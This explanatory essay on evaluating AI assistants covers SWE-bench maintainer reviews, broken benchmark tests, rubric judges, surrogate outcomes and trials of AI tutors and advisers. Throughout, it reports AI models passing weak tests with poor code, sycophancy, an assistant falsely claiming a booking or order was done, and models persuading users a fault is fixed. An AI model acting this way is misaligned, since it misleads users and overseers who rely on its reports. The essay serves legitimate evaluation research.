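SWE-bench Verified, long a standard test of coding models, contains 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model submits a change to the code, and an automated grader runs the project's tests on it. In a real project, a maintainer would also read the change and decide whether to merge it into the official code.

METR, which evaluates AI systems, published a comparison of these two standards in March 2026. It asked four active maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 changes written by five AI models, without telling them which changes were written by AI. The maintainers either accepted each change or asked for revisions and gave their main reason.

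Maintainers can be inconsistent, so the researchers also gave them 47 changes written by people that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. The researchers therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

Even after this adjustment, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The models scored on average 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' standard than by the automated grader's (standard error 2.7 points). The gap appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest.

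Many of the rejections concerned code quality, such as wordy code or a style that broke the project's conventions, rather than whether the program worked. Others were more serious because the change broke something else or did not fix the reported problem. Whether badly written but working code is a false pass depends on what the user wanted. Code quality is likely to matter more to someone who must maintain the code for years than to a student who needs a script for one afternoon.

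METR told maintainers to ignore the usual requirement that a change come with its own tests, which favored the models. But each model had only one attempt, which put it at a disadvantage to human developers, who normally revise a change after hearing the maintainer's objections. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and suggests that better prompting could remove many of the faults.

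The adjustment assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good AI changes about as often as they rejected the human ones. This may be wrong, because they may have recognised some of the human changes from their own projects. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the exact gap may not hold for the models of late 2026. Joel Becker, one of the researchers, points out in The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* that capabilities have been growing fast enough to close even large gaps soon. A stronger model would write less poor code, but the grader would be no better at detecting it.

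### Tests that reject good work

METR's researchers found few false failures. Maintainers would have accepted a rejected change for only one of the 27 problems covered by a small set of changes that the grader had rejected. OpenAI was much more critical of the same benchmark in February 2026. It audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

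The two results are compatible. OpenAI selected problems that models kept failing, where faulty tests are most likely. It also checked whether a test could reject a correct solution, while METR's researchers checked whether it had rejected one that a model wrote. OpenAI's finding means that at least 16% of all 500 problems have tests that could reject a correct solution. Its audit also found that some models had seen problems from the benchmark during training, so a pass did not always reflect skill.

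OpenAI then recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The best models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. Five experienced software engineers separately reviewed each flagged task, and their review put the number at 249.

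The faults fall into four groups, and they distort scores in different directions:

- **Overly strict tests** demand details that the task never mentioned. A request for a list of unpaid invoices might fail because the test expects a particular name for a function. This causes false failures.
- **Underspecified prompts** leave out requirements that hidden tests enforce, with the same effect.
- **Misleading prompts** point the model towards behaviour that the tests reject.
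- **Low-coverage tests** check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution can pass. This causes false passes.

The engineers found low-coverage tests in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents found them in only 4.1%. The agents were therefore less likely to notice tests that let bad work through. This is the more worrying kind of fault when the tests also supply rewards for training.

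If 30% of the tasks are broken, as OpenAI's figures indicate, sound tasks can contribute at most 70 percentage points to a score. A model that scored 80.3% must therefore have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some of those passes may be deserved, since a model can guess an unstated requirement correctly. Others may come from weak tests or remembered solutions, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone.

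OpenAI has an interest in these audits because its own models are scored on the tests, and their failures can be blamed on faulty tests. Still, it reported faults that make models look better as well as faults that make them look worse. A broader problem is that the tests came from real projects, whose developers wrote them to check one particular change and could ask each other what a vague request meant.

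### Extending checks with written criteria

If code with an automated grader is this hard to check, a reply about chest pain is harder still. Developers have tried to reach such work with rubrics, which are lists of specific criteria, each worth a number of points. A language model acts as judge and decides which criteria a reply meets. The score is usually

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{points for all criteria met}}{\text{largest possible number of points}}$$

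Suppose a rubric for a man with chest pain gives 10 points for telling him to call an ambulance, 6 for asking about breathlessness and 4 for plain language, and subtracts 8 for blaming a pulled muscle. A reply that tells him in plain language to call an ambulance, but also says the pain is surely from a pulled muscle, scores $(10+4-8)/20=0.3$.

HealthBench, which Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025, applies this method to 5,000 health conversations, using 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians. The model that judged whether replies met the criteria agreed with physicians roughly as well as physicians agreed with one another. This is good evidence that a model can apply physicians' criteria, but it doesn't show whether patients who follow high-scoring replies get better.

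Rubric scores can also serve as rewards in training. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared a small model trained on rubric scores with one trained on a judge's single overall rating. The rubric-trained model showed a relative improvement of up to 28% on a portion of HealthBench, so breaking quality into parts evidently helped. But HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, so the result shows that the model learned to satisfy expert criteria, not that its advice led to good outcomes.

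Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built GDPval, a set of office tasks such as preparing a report or a spreadsheet. Professionals compare the finished work without knowing who produced it. An automated judge agreed with the professionals 66% of the time, nearly as often as the professionals agreed with one another (71%).

Anthropic has applied written criteria to personal advice. Its researchers created artificial conversations about relationships, based on the kinds of pushback that had made Claude sycophantic. During training, Claude wrote two replies to each, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed Anthropic's published principles for Claude's behaviour. In tests that continued real conversations where earlier versions had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved on other subjects. The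 researchers do not credit the new training with all of the improvement, since much else had changed between the models. Claude also did the grading in both training and testing.

A rubric applied to a reply is closer to approval than to an outcome. It lists what experts expect a good answer to contain, so it is a form of the prejudgement that Silver and Sutton criticise. But it has a clear advantage over a user's thumbs-up, because the assistant had no chance to persuade the physicians who wrote the criteria. A persuasive reply that leaves out a required instruction to call an ambulance still fails that criterion.

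### What the judge gets to see

A judge resists persuasion better when the fault it is looking for is visible in what it reads. A transcript can show that Claude condemned a man's partner based only on his account, or that it dropped its objection as soon as he complained. The judge needs other evidence to establish whether the partner really lied, whether an assistant made the booking it claims to have made, or whether a cited study exists.

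If the judge can't check the assistant's claims, it is in the same position as the user, and training on its verdicts again rewards convincing claims. Adding criteria such as "the answer is accurate" does not help, because the judge has to assess accuracy from the same text. The judge may catch errors that the user would miss, but it will consistently reward errors that it shares with the assistant.

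Independent evidence helps the checker. The agents in OpenAI's audit could open the project's files, run the tests and look at how earlier attempts had failed. The fault categories they assigned matched the engineers' judgements in 74% of cases. Database records also helped GAUGE's supervisor judge. The evidence must not come from the assistant, because a model can select or invent evidence for a wrong answer, as Wen and colleagues found.

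A judge may not use the evidence it has access to, as happened with the T-shirt order in GAUGE. A developer can test for this by keeping the work fixed and changing only the assistant's closing message. In one version, the assistant would admit that an order remains unchanged, and in the other it would claim that everything is done. If the false claim scores higher, the judge is rewarding the claim, and training on its scores will produce more claims like it.

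## Can delayed outcomes be predicted early enough to use?

Even a perfect check of finished work shows only that the work was right when the assistant handed it over, but many people want a result that comes later. A student who gets full marks on tonight's homework with an assistant's help may be unable to solve similar problems alone in her June exam, which may matter far more to her. Research on mathematics teaching shows that early and later results can differ even when the early result is a test score rather than a rating.

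### Better practice, worse exams

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested two AI tutors that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. GPT Base worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. GPT Tutor was told to give hints without revealing the full answer, and its prompt included correct solutions and the teachers' list of common mistakes.

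The experiment ran over four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked on practice problems, and then they sat an exam on very similar problems without books or laptops. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise with GPT Base, with GPT Tutor, or with only their textbooks and notes. Independent graders marked both the practice problems and the exam.

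The table gives average scores out of 100. For the two tutors, it adds their estimated effects to the textbook group's average.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but made almost no difference to exam scores. The practice scores were a form of verified task success, so flattery cannot explain why they rose when exam scores did not. Students had the program's help during practice, so only the exam measured what they could do alone.

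Students seem to have used GPT Base mainly to get answers. A typical message was "what is the answer?", and when Bastani and colleagues asked GPT Base this question, it answered correctly only 51% of the time. Its errors in reasoning lowered the students' practice scores but had no detectable effect on the matching exam problems. This suggests that the students copied the solutions without learning from them, so a more accurate model could do just as much harm.

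Students who had used GPT Base did worse in the exam than the textbook group, but did not think they had done worse or learned less. Those who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done better, although they had not. Both groups were also willing to give up more exam time for access to the tutor, about 2.5 minutes for GPT Base and 3.7 for GPT Tutor.

Choosing between the two AI tutors by practice scores would still have led to the better one, but the scores did not show that neither tutor improved on a textbook and that one was harmful. An A/B test between two versions of an assistant can easily miss this because it has no group working without the assistant.

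The students took the exam minutes after practicing, so the experiment does not show what they remembered later. Still, it suggests that developers can quickly learn something about lasting benefit by testing users without access to the assistant.

### Good calculus marks, weaker results later

An unaided exam can also be a poor predictor of later outcomes. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, studied 10,534 students at the United States Air Force Academy, where everyone must take core courses in mathematics, science and engineering. The academy assigns students to professors at random, and all sections of a course follow the same syllabus and take the same exam. In calculus, each professor marks one question for every student, so a lenient professor cannot raise the marks of only his or her own class.

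Carrell and West estimated how much each professor of introductory calculus affected their students' marks in that course and in later courses that build on it. They then ranked the professors on both effects and on the students' evaluations of their teaching.

| Rankings compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Calculus marks and later marks | −0.68 |
| Student evaluations and calculus marks | 0.36 |
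| Student evaluations and later marks | −0.31 |

The professor whose students did worst in later courses ranked seventh for their calculus marks and sixth in the evaluations. The evaluations and the calculus exam broadly agreed, so checking one against the other would have given no reason to doubt either.

The −0.68 figure probably exaggerates the conflict because it compares estimated rankings. The statistical model behind the rankings implies a correlation of only about −0.15 between the two effects, which is not distinguishable from zero. The effects were also small. Having a clearly better professor than average changed a student's calculus mark by about 0.6 percentage points. The safest conclusion is that good calculus results did not predict good results later. The evidence against student evaluations is somewhat firmer. Higher scores on each of the six survey questions went with worse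 later results, three significantly at the 5% level and three at the 10% level.

Students of senior professors did worse in calculus but better afterwards, and Carrell and West can only guess why. Professors saw the exam in advance, and the less experienced ones may have taught closely to it while senior colleagues covered more material. Training an AI tutor to raise marks on a known exam would likewise reward it for teaching closely to that exam.

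### What waiting costs

The most direct solution is to wait for the later result, but developers now often replace models within weeks. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o was in full use for only a few days. If a company releases a tutor in January and collects exam results in June, it may have already withdrawn that product, and the results come too late to influence the release.

Social networks, streaming services and other online platforms have had this problem for years. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year. A typical experiment lasts three days to three months, but the companies care most about results over a quarter or a year. The report says companies may face a similar problem when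 they adjust a chatbot's model or system prompt.

A result that arrives after a model version has been replaced can still be useful if it concerns a choice developers face with every new model, such as whether a tutor should give answers or hints. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines the results of many studies, found no significant difference in learning between model versions, even though ChatGPT-4 beats ChatGPT-3.5 on tests of reasoning. This is weak evidence that the versions are equivalent, since a real difference can fail to reach significance. An update that makes a model more persuasive may also matter more to users than one that makes it better at reasoning.

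### Predicting the outcome from early measurements

Doctors who cannot wait years to see whether a cancer drug prolongs life often look at whether it shrinks the tumour. Tumour size is then a surrogate, an early measurement used to predict a delayed outcome. Simulated hindsight, used in the *RLHS* experiments, also avoids the wait, but it relies on a model's forecast instead of an early measurement.

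In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice stated the condition that a good surrogate must meet:

$$W \perp Y \mid S, X$$

Here $W$ is the treatment, such as the version of an assistant, $Y$ is the delayed outcome, $S$ is the surrogate, and $X$ is what we knew about the person beforehand. The formula means that once we know $S$ and $X$, also knowing $W$ doesn't help us predict $Y$. If quiz scores are a valid surrogate for exam scores, students with the same quiz score and the same earlier grades should on average do equally well in the exam, whichever version of the tutor they used. GPT Base's practice scores would be far from meeting this condition.

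A single measurement rarely meets the condition, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several. Their method needs two sets of data. One comes from the experiment, where the researcher knows each person's treatment and early measurements but not yet the outcome. The other consists of older records with the same early measurements and the eventual outcome. The calculation has three steps:

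1. From the older records, the researcher estimates the average outcome for people with each combination of early measurements and background. This prediction is the surrogate index:

$$\mu(s,x)=E[\,Y\mid S=s,\;X=x,\;\text{older records}\,]$$

2. The researcher uses $\mu$ to give every person in the experiment a predicted outcome.
3. If the experiment assigned people at random, the difference between the two groups' average predictions is the estimated long-term effect:

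$$\tau=E[\mu(S,X)\mid W=1]-E[\mu(S,X)\mid W=0]$$

Athey and colleagues give the example of a policy maker who wants to know whether smaller classes would help more pupils finish high school. Suppose, with invented figures, that smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In the older records, the graduation rate is 0.5 percentage points higher for each extra point in mathematics and 0.3 percentage points higher for each extra point in reading. The predicted increase in the graduation rate is $4\times0.5+2\times0.3=2.6$ percentage points.

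The estimate is correct under three assumptions. First, the two groups in the experiment must be alike apart from the treatment, after adjusting for known background differences. Second, Prentice's condition must hold. Third, the early measurements must predict the outcome in the experiment as they did in the older records, an assumption Athey and colleagues call comparability.

Random assignment satisfies the first assumption. The other two are harder to defend. Prentice's condition cannot be tested with these two sets of data, because nobody in the experiment has a recorded outcome yet.

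Athey and colleagues tested the method on a case where the outcome was already known. California had run a job-training experiment in four places and followed people for nine years. The researchers set aside the long-term results from Riverside and tried to predict them with records from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego. Using only employment in the first six quarters, they came close to the programme's actual effect on employment over nine years. Their estimate also had a standard error 35% smaller than that of a direct measurement, because the prediction leaves out changes in people's working lives unrelated to the training.

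The job-training standards did much worse than this in the studies by Heckman and colleagues. One likely reason is that six quarters of employment history contain more information about a person than a single reading after 13 weeks. The tasks also differed, since Athey and colleagues predicted a programme's average effect, while Heckman and colleagues asked which groups of trainees had gained most.

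*Targeting for long-term outcomes (2020)* reports a similar success in business. From the second month on, estimates based on a surrogate index were indistinguishable from the effect on actual revenue over 18 months. The early data were useful for predicting long-term revenue, but targeting customers simply to maximise revenue over the first one to six months did no detectably better than the company's existing practice.

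### When a surrogate points the wrong way

Sometimes a treatment improves the surrogate but makes the real outcome worse, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. In the best-known case, doctors prescribed drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, because patients who have them frequently are more likely to die. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, in patients whose irregular beats the drugs had reduced. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo.

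*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices (2024)* describes two ways a surrogate can fail. A treatment may affect the outcome by a route that the early measurements miss, as the heart drugs did. Or something unmeasured may influence both the surrogate and the outcome. For example, a person with plenty of free time will use an assistant often both this week and next year, so estimates based on older records are too high when they predict how much a rise in this week's use would add to next year's. *The Proximal Surrogate Index (2026)* also proposes a method for handling such hidden influences.

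Another danger with AI assistants is that many convenient surrogates are consequences of success rather than causes of it. Customers may not come back because their problem is solved or because they have accepted a false explanation. Counts of reopened support tickets have the same ambiguity.

Consider an invented case. An internet provider wants to know how many customers' problems its assistant really solves, and uses non-return as a surrogate. Under the old model, 50% of users do not come back with the same problem. A careful follow-up finds that 80% of those users had it solved, compared with 20% of those who did come back. The true success rate is

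$$0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.2=0.50$$

The provider then introduces a more persuasive model, and non-return rises to 60%. If the old percentages still applied, success would rise to $0.6\times0.8+0.4\times0.2=0.56$. Suppose instead only 60% of non-returning users had their problem solved. The table gives the results for 100 users.

| | Old model | New model, as predicted | New model, in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
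| Did not return, problem solved | 40 | 48 | 36 |
| Did not return, problem not solved | 10 | 12 | 24 |
| Returned, problem solved | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Returned, problem not solved | 40 | 32 | 32 |
| **Total solved** | **50** | **56** | **44** |

The surrogate predicts a gain of six percentage points, but the true success rate falls by six. The new model breaks Prentice's condition because the chance that a non-returning user has a working connection now depends on which model they talked to. If the share of non-returning users with a solved problem falls below the break-even point of 70%, the new model is worse than the old one, even though the surrogate predicts an improvement.

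More surrogates would help only if they measured something different. A customer who wrongly believes the fault is fixed will also click thumbs-up, close the ticket and make no complaint. Combining these signals into an index would raise the prediction further and make it look more reliable because the signals agree. An automatic test of the line would be far more useful, because convincing the customer that the fault is fixed would not change the result.

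Experience from online platforms seems more reassuring at first. Most participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe thought that short-term and long-term effects rarely point in opposite directions. In a review of 200 A/B tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the one after two months in 95% of cases. Workshop participants also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the short-term effect on the metric that the company cares about in the long run.

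However, the known reversals mostly involve content quality, and sycophancy is a quality problem. Facebook removed some of the quality checks from its ranking formula for a random group of users. The checks against clickbait and ad-heavy pages made the most difference. After a month these users were more active by most measures and were shown about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. When Microsoft deliberately made some Bing search results less relevant, people at first worked harder at rephrasing their searches, but later they came back less often.

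These long-term results also mostly measure engagement and revenue, which can stay high while users remain misled. The 95% agreement at Netflix is therefore weak evidence that short-term signals predict lasting benefit.

### Measuring the link again

The internet provider could repair its surrogate by measuring again, after each update, how often users who don't return have working connections. It would test the connections of a random sample of these users. With a large enough sample, it would find that about 60% of the connections worked, and would correct its estimate from 56% to 44%. Phoning the users would be less reliable, because those who believed a false explanation would repeat it.

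This remedy works when someone can check the true outcome within days. If the outcome takes six months, re-estimating the link also takes six months, and by then that version of the assistant may no longer be in use.

A developer can still study how stable the link has been. If between 79% and 81% of non-returning users had working connections under each of the last five versions, 80% is a fair guess for the sixth, provided the developer built it the same way. Workshop participants generally preferred links learned from past experiments to links learned from ordinary user records, but few platforms have run enough long experiments to learn them well. Such links also assume that the new change resembles the earlier ones, and participants thought people should adjust a prediction when they know the change is different. For example, a developer who trained the new model with an added reward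 for thumbs-up clicks would have good reason to distrust the old 80%.

### Long-running holdout groups

A long-running holdout group is a random set of users who keep an old version, or go without a feature, for months while everyone else gets updates. Facebook's two-year comparison worked this way. Without it, the company would have seen only the rise in activity after a month.

AI assistants change so often that comparing users with a holdout group usually measures the combined effect of many updates. Suppose a company keeps 1% of its users on the January model until July, while the others get five updates. Its surrogate predicts that each update adds two percentage points to the success rate, or ten in all. If a careful check in July shows that the other users' success rate is only one point higher, the surrogate has greatly overstated the improvement. The company still can't tell which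 updates fell short, so the holdout is a better test of the surrogate than of any single model.

Holdouts have drawbacks too. The company has to keep an old model running, and the users who stay on it miss improvements, including safety fixes. Some will try the newer version elsewhere, which makes the comparison less reliable. If a version turns out to be harmful, the company should not leave anyone on it just to learn what happens after six months. A holdout also needs a sound outcome to compare, and tracking return visits for two years does not make them a sound outcome.

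A long experiment can stay relevant if it holds a behaviour constant instead of a model. A tutoring company could randomly assign some students to a tutor that gives hints and others to one that gives answers, then keep each student's setting through every upgrade. The company would still have to choose between hints and answers after the June exam, and the results could help it decide, although the effect might have changed as the models improved.

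### Combining fast and slow feedback

Recommender systems, which choose the videos or posts each user sees, also have plenty of early data but must wait for the results that matter. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how YouTube uses both. Language models propose changes to the system that ranks videos, including changes to the reward it learns from. A fast program runs every five minutes to suggest changes and score them on recorded data. A slower program ranks the candidates once a day, sends the most promising ones to live experiments, and stops experiments that go badly. The live results take days or weeks.

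Both programs read the same journal of past changes, which lists each change's early score and any live result. If a certain kind of change has scored well on recorded data but failed with real users, the fast program can avoid proposing more like it. YouTube has put several of the resulting changes into use.

An assistant's developer could copy this arrangement, using a cheap judge as the fast signal and real outcomes as the slow one. The developer would not have to assume a fixed link between the two, because each late result would correct the early scores. But the journal contains only past failures, so a model that had found a new way to persuade people would look like a success until the slow results came in. The slow results must also reflect whether the assistant helped. YouTube's are business metrics such as long-term engagement, which a pleasing but unhelpful assistant could also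 improve.

A longer delay also leaves fewer chances to correct an assistant. A coding tool such as Cursor, which can learn from its users' reactions within hours, could be corrected many times in a month, but a tutor judged by a summer exam could be corrected only once a year. A tutoring company could correct its assistant more often by giving a random sample of students a short test, taken without the assistant, every few weeks. It could then check each summer whether those tests still predicted exam results.

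## Can a later result be credited to the assistant?

A student who practised with an AI tutor may do well in the summer exam because of the tutor, or because she had a good teacher or revised harder than usual. To credit the tutor, a developer has to know how she would have done without it, which nobody can observe for a single student.

### From a response to a result

An assistant's response affects a person's life in steps. Suppose an unemployed man asks why nobody answers his job applications, and the assistant tells him that his CV hides his experience. If he believes this, he may rewrite the CV, and the new version may get him an interview and eventually a job.

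Other things also affect each of these steps. His sister may already have told him the same thing about his CV. He may accept the advice but feel too discouraged to act on it, or he may rewrite the CV only because the job centre requires it. Whether a better CV leads to a job depends on local employers, the other applicants and luck.

The effect also shrinks along the way. If the assistant changes the result only by getting people to do something they would not otherwise have done, then

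$$\text{effect on the result}=a\times b$$

Here $a$ is the extra share of users who act because of the response, and $b$ is the amount by which acting raises their chance of a good result. Suppose the advice leads an extra 20% of users to rewrite their CVs, and rewriting raises their chance of finding work within three months by five percentage points. The advice would raise the success rate among all users by only $0.2\times5=1$ percentage point.

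### Comparing users with non-users

Comparing people who asked the assistant with people who didn't is the simplest check, but it can be badly misleading because people with harder problems may be more likely to ask. In the invented example below, the assistant raises everyone's chance of finding work by five percentage points, from 60% to 65% in easy cases and from 20% to 25% in hard ones.

| | Easy cases who found work | Hard cases who found work | Overall success rate |
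|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 users | 195 of 300 | 175 of 700 | 37% |
| 1,000 non-users | 420 of 700 | 60 of 300 | 48% |

The assistant helped every kind of user but appears to have lowered their success rate by 11 points. The error can also go the other way, since a useless assistant will appear to help if the most energetic jobseekers try every tool available.

Comparing the same people before and after they use an assistant can mislead, because people often ask for help when things are at their worst and some would have recovered anyway. Repeated use also changes how people see an assistant. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some chatbots used personal information to tailor their replies and others did not. People's views of the chatbot's competence and usefulness changed mainly because they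 kept using it. Without the group that got untailored replies, a company could have credited those changes to personalisation.

Random assignment removes the difference in case difficulty between the groups in the jobseekers example. With equal numbers of easy and hard cases in each group, 45% of jobseekers with the assistant would find work, compared with 40% of those without it, which correctly shows the five-point gain.

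Even then, the trial measures only the assistant's average effect. Among 1,000 jobseekers with the assistant, 450 would find work, but about 400 would have found it anyway. If the assistant harmed nobody's chances, about 50 people found work because of it, and no record would identify them. A developer who treated every new job as proof of good advice would be wrong in about eight cases out of nine.

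### How many users a trial needs

Small effects are hard to distinguish from chance. If a share $p$ of people succeed in each of two groups of $n$ people, the standard error of the difference between the groups is $\sqrt{2p(1-p)/n}$. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $d$ at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs $d$ to be about 2.8 standard errors. Since $2\times2.8^2$ is roughly 16, this gives

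$$n\approx\frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

The table applies the formula to a result that about half of people achieve ($p=0.5$). The last column shows how many people the researcher has to recruit if only 5% report what happened.

| True difference | Results needed in each group | Recruits in each group if 5% report |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,600 | 32,000 |
| 1 point | 40,000 | 800,000 |
| 0.1 point | 4 million | 80 million |

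With two groups, the bottom row requires 160 million recruits, about a third of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025. A difference of a tenth of a percentage point is still worth detecting for a product of that size, because it amounts to 100,000 people for every 100 million who seek the same result.

If only 5% of people respond, a trial must recruit 20 times as many. Recruitment rises even more steeply when few people act on the advice, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. In the CV example, rewriting helps by five percentage points. A trial with 1,600 people per group could detect that effect if everyone in one group rewrote their CV and nobody in the other did. But the advice leads only an extra 20% of people to rewrite theirs, which cuts the effect to one point and raises the number needed to 40,000 per group.

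Academic trials are much smaller because they usually look for larger effects on questionnaire scores. Akbulut and colleagues aimed for 380 people per group to have at least a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. A trial of that size can detect a moderate change in attitudes but would probably miss a one-percentage-point change in the share of people who find work.

### Advice that people follow

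Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*, measured several steps of the chain in a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the United Kingdom. Most participants spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies and interests. About 95% of participants answered a second survey two to three weeks later.

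By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group, who had also received some suggestions. Even among people who had rated their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed the advice.

The advice did not improve well-being more than the hobby conversations did. Immediately afterwards, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group, but by the second survey the difference had disappeared. Giving the chatbot personal details about the user raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The personalized advice also led to slightly better well-being than advice without those details, but no better than talking about hobbies.

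Well-being improved more among people who followed the advice than among people who did not, but the same was true in the hobby group, so this difference alone does not show that the advice worked. People who carry out a chatbot's suggestions may have already been readier to change their lives, or more inclined to give researchers favourable answers. Random assignment does not remove these differences, because people chose whether to follow the advice. Researchers therefore normally compare everyone assigned to each group, including those who ignored the advice, which is called an intention-to-treat analysis.

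Users' own explanations were no more reliable. Users who followed the advice rated how much it had made them feel better about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who didn't, whether the advice concerned a personal problem or a hobby. The control group also guards against blaming an assistant unfairly. Roughly 6 to 8% of people in each group moved into the range that suggests clinical depression or anxiety, which could easily have looked like harm from the advice without a control group.

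All these outcomes were self-reported, including whether people followed the advice. Because everyone talked to a chatbot, the trial also cannot show whether using one is better than not using one.

A trial with a different control group can give a more favourable result. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, randomly assigned 486 American students to either a well-being app with an AI chatbot or a waiting list. Over six weeks, students with the app reported more positive feelings and a greater fall in loneliness, but no significant change in depression, anxiety or stress. The researchers acknowledge that some of the benefit could come from feeling supported or expecting to improve, neither of which the waiting list offered. Two of them work for the company that makes the app, and a third holds shares in it.

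Business results reflect a user's feelings less directly. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2023, later revised), Nicholas Otis, Rowan Clarke and colleagues ran a five-month randomised trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. Some received a GPT-4 adviser through WhatsApp, and the others received a standard business guide. The adviser had no detectable average effect on the owners' self-reported revenue and profit.

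The adviser's average effect combined gains and losses. Owners whose businesses had been doing well gained roughly 15 to 20% from the adviser, depending on the version of the paper, while those who had been struggling did roughly 8 to 10% worse. Judging from the message logs, struggling owners seem to have asked for help with harder problems, which may explain the difference. The researchers did not assign the problems, so this explanation is less certain than the main result. Whatever the cause, the average alone would be a poor guide for a developer deciding whether the adviser was safe to offer to everyone.

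### People who will not go without AI

METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) is one of the clearest comparisons of how helpful an assistant feels with how much it helps. In the trial, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 real tasks, with AI use randomly allowed or disallowed for each. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%. Yet the programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster, so relying on their opinions alone would have led to the opposite conclusion. *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* treats this gap as the paper's central result.

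Working time is known as soon as a task ends, so it is not a delayed outcome. But the trial is strong evidence that even experts can misjudge an assistant's effect on work they have just done. Most people judging whether a chatbot's career advice helped them last year have much less evidence.

A second experiment began in August 2025 with more programmers and newer tools. Programmers from the original trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. The plausible range for each estimate included no effect. METR (2026) considers these data unreliable, mainly because more programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. The people who benefit most from AI are probably the least willing to give it up, so this experiment is likely to underestimate the benefit.

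METR's *February 2026 progress report* notes that many programmers also run several AI agents at once, which makes the time spent on any one task hard to interpret. *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes the researchers as saying that AI probably speeds programmers up more than it did in early 2025, but that their data is "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

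Consumer trials face a similar problem when people in the control group use another assistant. Suppose 90% of the people assigned an assistant use it, but 40% of the control group use a similar one elsewhere. Assignment then raises use by only 50 percentage points, so the difference between the groups will be about half the true effect. By the sample-size formula, the trial needs four times as many people as it would if everyone followed their assignment.

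The researcher can estimate the full effect by dividing the observed difference by 0.5, if offering an assistant affects people only by changing whether they use one. This estimate applies to people whose use depended on the assignment and excludes those who would have used AI in either group, who may be the heaviest users.

### Effects on other people

A trial can measure its participants' outcomes correctly and still mislead if their gains come at other people's expense. Suppose 200 people apply for 100 jobs, and a researcher randomly gives half of them an assistant that improves applications. If 60 of the assisted applicants and 40 of the others are hired, the trial shows a gain of 20 percentage points. But there are only 100 jobs, so giving everyone the assistant would leave the success rate at 50%.

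Researchers can limit this problem by assigning whole towns or schools instead of individuals, much as the mathematics trial in Turkey assigned whole classes. Such trials need more participants because people in the same town or class tend to have similar results.

An assistant can also change how its user gets on with other people. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of this with 1,364 Americans. The researchers randomly assigned people to discuss personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to have no chatbot. All three chatbots ran on the same version of GPT-4o. The sycophantic one was instructed to support the user's views. The neutral one offered several perspectives, and a second step removed any affirming language.

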